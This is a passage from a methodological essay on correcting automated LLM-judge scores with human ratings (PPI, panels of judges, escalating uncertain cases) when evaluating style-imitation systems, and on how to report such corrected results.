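The correction is reliable only if the texts that people rate are typical of the rest. Researchers should choose them at random rather than take the first 200 or the ones that look interesting. They also shouldn't use those texts to improve the judge's prompt. If they adjust the prompt until the judge's ratings match people's ratings on 200 texts, the match will usually be worse on the other 2,000, so the correction will be too small.

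Arawjo suggests at least 30 human ratings for each system, and doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15. Even with 30 ratings, a judge that disagrees with people 5% of the time would agree with them on every text about one time in five, and PPI would then treat it as free of error. Arawjo's provisional remedy is to add two invented disagreements, one in each direction, and to disclose them.

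When researchers compare systems, the human ratings must cover every system. Suppose a judge gives systems A and B the same average score, 3.9, but overrates A by 0.4 and B by 0.1. The corrected averages are 3.5 and 3.8. If people had rated only A's texts, researchers would have subtracted 0.4 from both scores and concluded that the systems were equal.

This can easily happen when one system writes shorter texts. In a simulated example, Arawjo tested instructions that made an assistant's feedback plainer and shorter, using a judge that rewarded length. The judge's raw scores showed a change of −0.08 on a 25-point scale, although the true improvement was 1.5. Correcting the scores with 15 human ratings of each version gave an estimated improvement of 1.43, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

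Arawjo also gives an example with real data, 860 texts by students learning English, on four topics. Six model judges from different companies scored the writing, and their average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human ratings. The judges' uncorrected scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but scores from trained raters, who had rated every text, did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06. With 30 human ratings per topic, the difference was not significant in a PPI-corrected test (p = 0.31).

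A model judge's scores need correcting even when they agree closely with human ratings. In Arawjo's simulations with 5-point ratings, uncorrected scores produced the most false findings when agreement was very high, around 0.80 to 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error produces a narrow margin of error around a biased gap in scores, which makes the gap look significant.

Correcting each model's scores separately can still fail if the judge is very poor. On the biology questions in Fiedler's study, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Inverting the judge's error rates, with the same rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its 95% interval (5.9 to 23.7) excluded the true gap.

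To compare two imitation systems, researchers should have people rate both systems' texts for the same randomly chosen prompts, covering many authors. They can then apply PPI to the gap between the two systems' scores on each prompt. The relevant correlation is between the human gap and the judge's gap, which may be lower than the correlation between their scores. For example, if people and the judge both give high scores to imitations of an easy author, the correlation between their scores rises, but the effect cancels out when one system's score is subtracted from the other's.

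### Whose ratings to buy

PPI treats the human ratings as the truth, so the choice of raters determines what the corrected score measures. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, prompted AI won 29% of style comparisons with experts and 51% with general readers. Correcting the same judge with each group's ratings would therefore give two very different win rates, each correct for its own group. The study's per-author figures combine one expert verdict with every seven from general readers. Pooling the ratings in that proportion would give a win rate of 48%, which almost completely hides the experts' opinion.

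Using experts instead of general readers doesn't make an overall win rate much more precise. Two hundred independent verdicts from either group have a margin of error of about ±6 or 7 points. Experts' verdicts are more predictable, so a good model judge can improve the precision of their estimate more, but experts also cost more. A better reason to hire them is that the claim is about trained readers, as it might be for a literary pastiche. For imitations of newsletters written for the public, general readers are the right choice despite their low kappa.

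General readers are a poor choice for testing whether an author could plausibly have written a text. Cho and colleagues avoided human evaluation of their imitations, citing their own results and earlier evidence that untrained people judge stylistic similarity less reliably than models do. Correcting a model judge to match these readers could therefore make it less accurate. Expert readers, or texts of known authorship, would give a better standard.

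Users' own ratings are the most relevant for a personal email assistant, but automatic measures may predict them badly. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four model judges on a personalised research tool. Even with access to each user's papers and six examples, the judges predicted which outputs users would like no better than always guessing the more common answer. The task differed from style imitation, but both depend on individual preferences.

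The evidence on personal style comes from an embedding rather than a model judge, but PPI works with any automatic score. Baumler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.244 between participants' ratings of their own style and embedding similarity, and *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) reproduced that figure from the data. At that correlation, adding an embedding would make ratings from 200 authors about as informative as ratings from 211. A study of author acceptance should therefore rely almost entirely on the authors' own ratings, and it needs many authors because each can rate only imitations of themselves.

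### Panels of judges

Using several model judges costs less than hiring people. Choosing judges from different model families can reduce the effect of each judge's preference for text from its own family, but the judges may still make the same mistakes.

Kohli tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth about

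k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only about 2.2. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could never raise this above 2.6.

On one dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, the best single judge 71.8%, and the average judge about 67.5%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel is a reasonable precaution when researchers don't know which judge is best. But they need human ratings to find out, and they could use those same ratings to correct a single judge.

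*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss in a panel of ten judges, which was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. The panel's 1,000 votes on 100 pairs are therefore also clustered judgements.

In tests on style by Jangra and colleagues, panels of language models did worse than GPT-4.1 alone. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel members changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that represented each model family equally.

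PPI can use a panel's average score in place of a single judge's. The panel is worth its extra cost if its scores correlate more strongly with people's than the best single judge's do. Arawjo's six judges came from six companies but still shared a bias, which could be detected only with the human ratings.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Another way to save on human ratings is to accept the model judge's verdicts when it is confident and ask people about the rest. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) provides the evidence closest to style, from a study of narrative similarity. Each judge saw a reference story and two candidates, and chose the candidate with the more similar narrative. On 100 such sets, two human raters agreed with each other 86% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed with them 81% of the time on average. When GPT-5 rated its confidence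 5 out of 5, agreement rose to 92.8%.

Agreement was lower on the comparisons most like a test of two imitation systems. When a person wrote the reference story and two different models wrote the candidates, GPT-5 agreed with people 68% of the time, and people agreed with each other 73% of the time. There were only 11 such sets, but the result suggests that people may also find it hard to judge the cases a model judge passes to them. If so, each pair would need several raters or an option to call a tie.

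Unanimity in a panel could also be a sign of confidence, but a weaker one than it seems. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those items. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on almost all of them.

To compare models more closely within three smaller groups, Thennal and Hatzel kept only GPT-5's top-confidence verdicts. This makes individual verdicts more reliable but removes close cases, as dropping ties does. With this filter, GPT-5 judged a model's story closer to a human story than to another model's story in at most 3.9% of cases. A different automatic method, with no filter and a larger set of models, gave 9% to 17%. The methods and models may explain part of the difference, but a confidence filter can also make a moderate preference look extreme.

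Referring uncertain cases to people instead of discarding them avoids this, but errors in the confident verdicts remain. Suppose a judge is confident on 70% of pairs and picks system A in 60% of those. People judge the other 30% and pick A half of the time, so A's win rate is

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.57

Now suppose people also check a random sample of the confident verdicts and choose A less often than the judge did, by 5 percentage points. The corrected win rate is 0.70 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.535. Without that sample, researchers couldn't detect the bias. They also shouldn't use human ratings of the uncertain pairs to correct the confident verdicts, because the judge may make different errors in the two groups.

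Kohli describes *Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 method by Jung and colleagues that uses a single model's confidence to decide when to involve people, with mathematical guarantees of reliability. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang and colleagues combine human and model verdicts to estimate the probabilities that the first text wins, the second wins, or the two tie. Researchers can then send pairs with no clear outcome to people for review. The method's uncertainty was higher on pairs where human raters disagreed, so it can also help researchers find comparisons with no clear winner.

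### Reporting corrected results

Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 AI benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 set out what researchers should report when a model judge produces the scores.

Arawjo asks for the judge's exact version and prompt, how researchers chose the texts for human rating, who the raters were, and how well they agreed. The report should also give the squared correlation between human and judge scores for each system, the corrected estimate with its interval, and the effective number of human ratings. Fiedler's list also includes whether the systems shared a correction and which sources of randomness the interval covers. If the judge is much less accurate on one system's texts, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than searching for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

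*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* corrects the estimate by inverting the judge's error rates, and proposes dividing the human ratings between types of response to narrow the confidence interval. This method can reuse one set of ratings for several systems only if the judge is equally accurate on all of them, and checking that requires ratings for each system anyway. DIAL, by Cai and colleagues, is another option when there are many systems and few human comparisons. For two or three imitation systems, PPI++ with separate human ratings for each is the safer default, because a poor judge then reduces precision only slightly.

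An adequate report of PPI for the example at the start of this section could be short: "The judge's average for system A was 3.9. After correction, the estimate was 3.5 (95% interval 3.4 to 3.6), based on expert ratings of 200 texts chosen at random from 2,200. The squared correlation between expert and judge scores was 0.27." Readers could infer from the last figure that nearly all of the precision came from the expert ratings.
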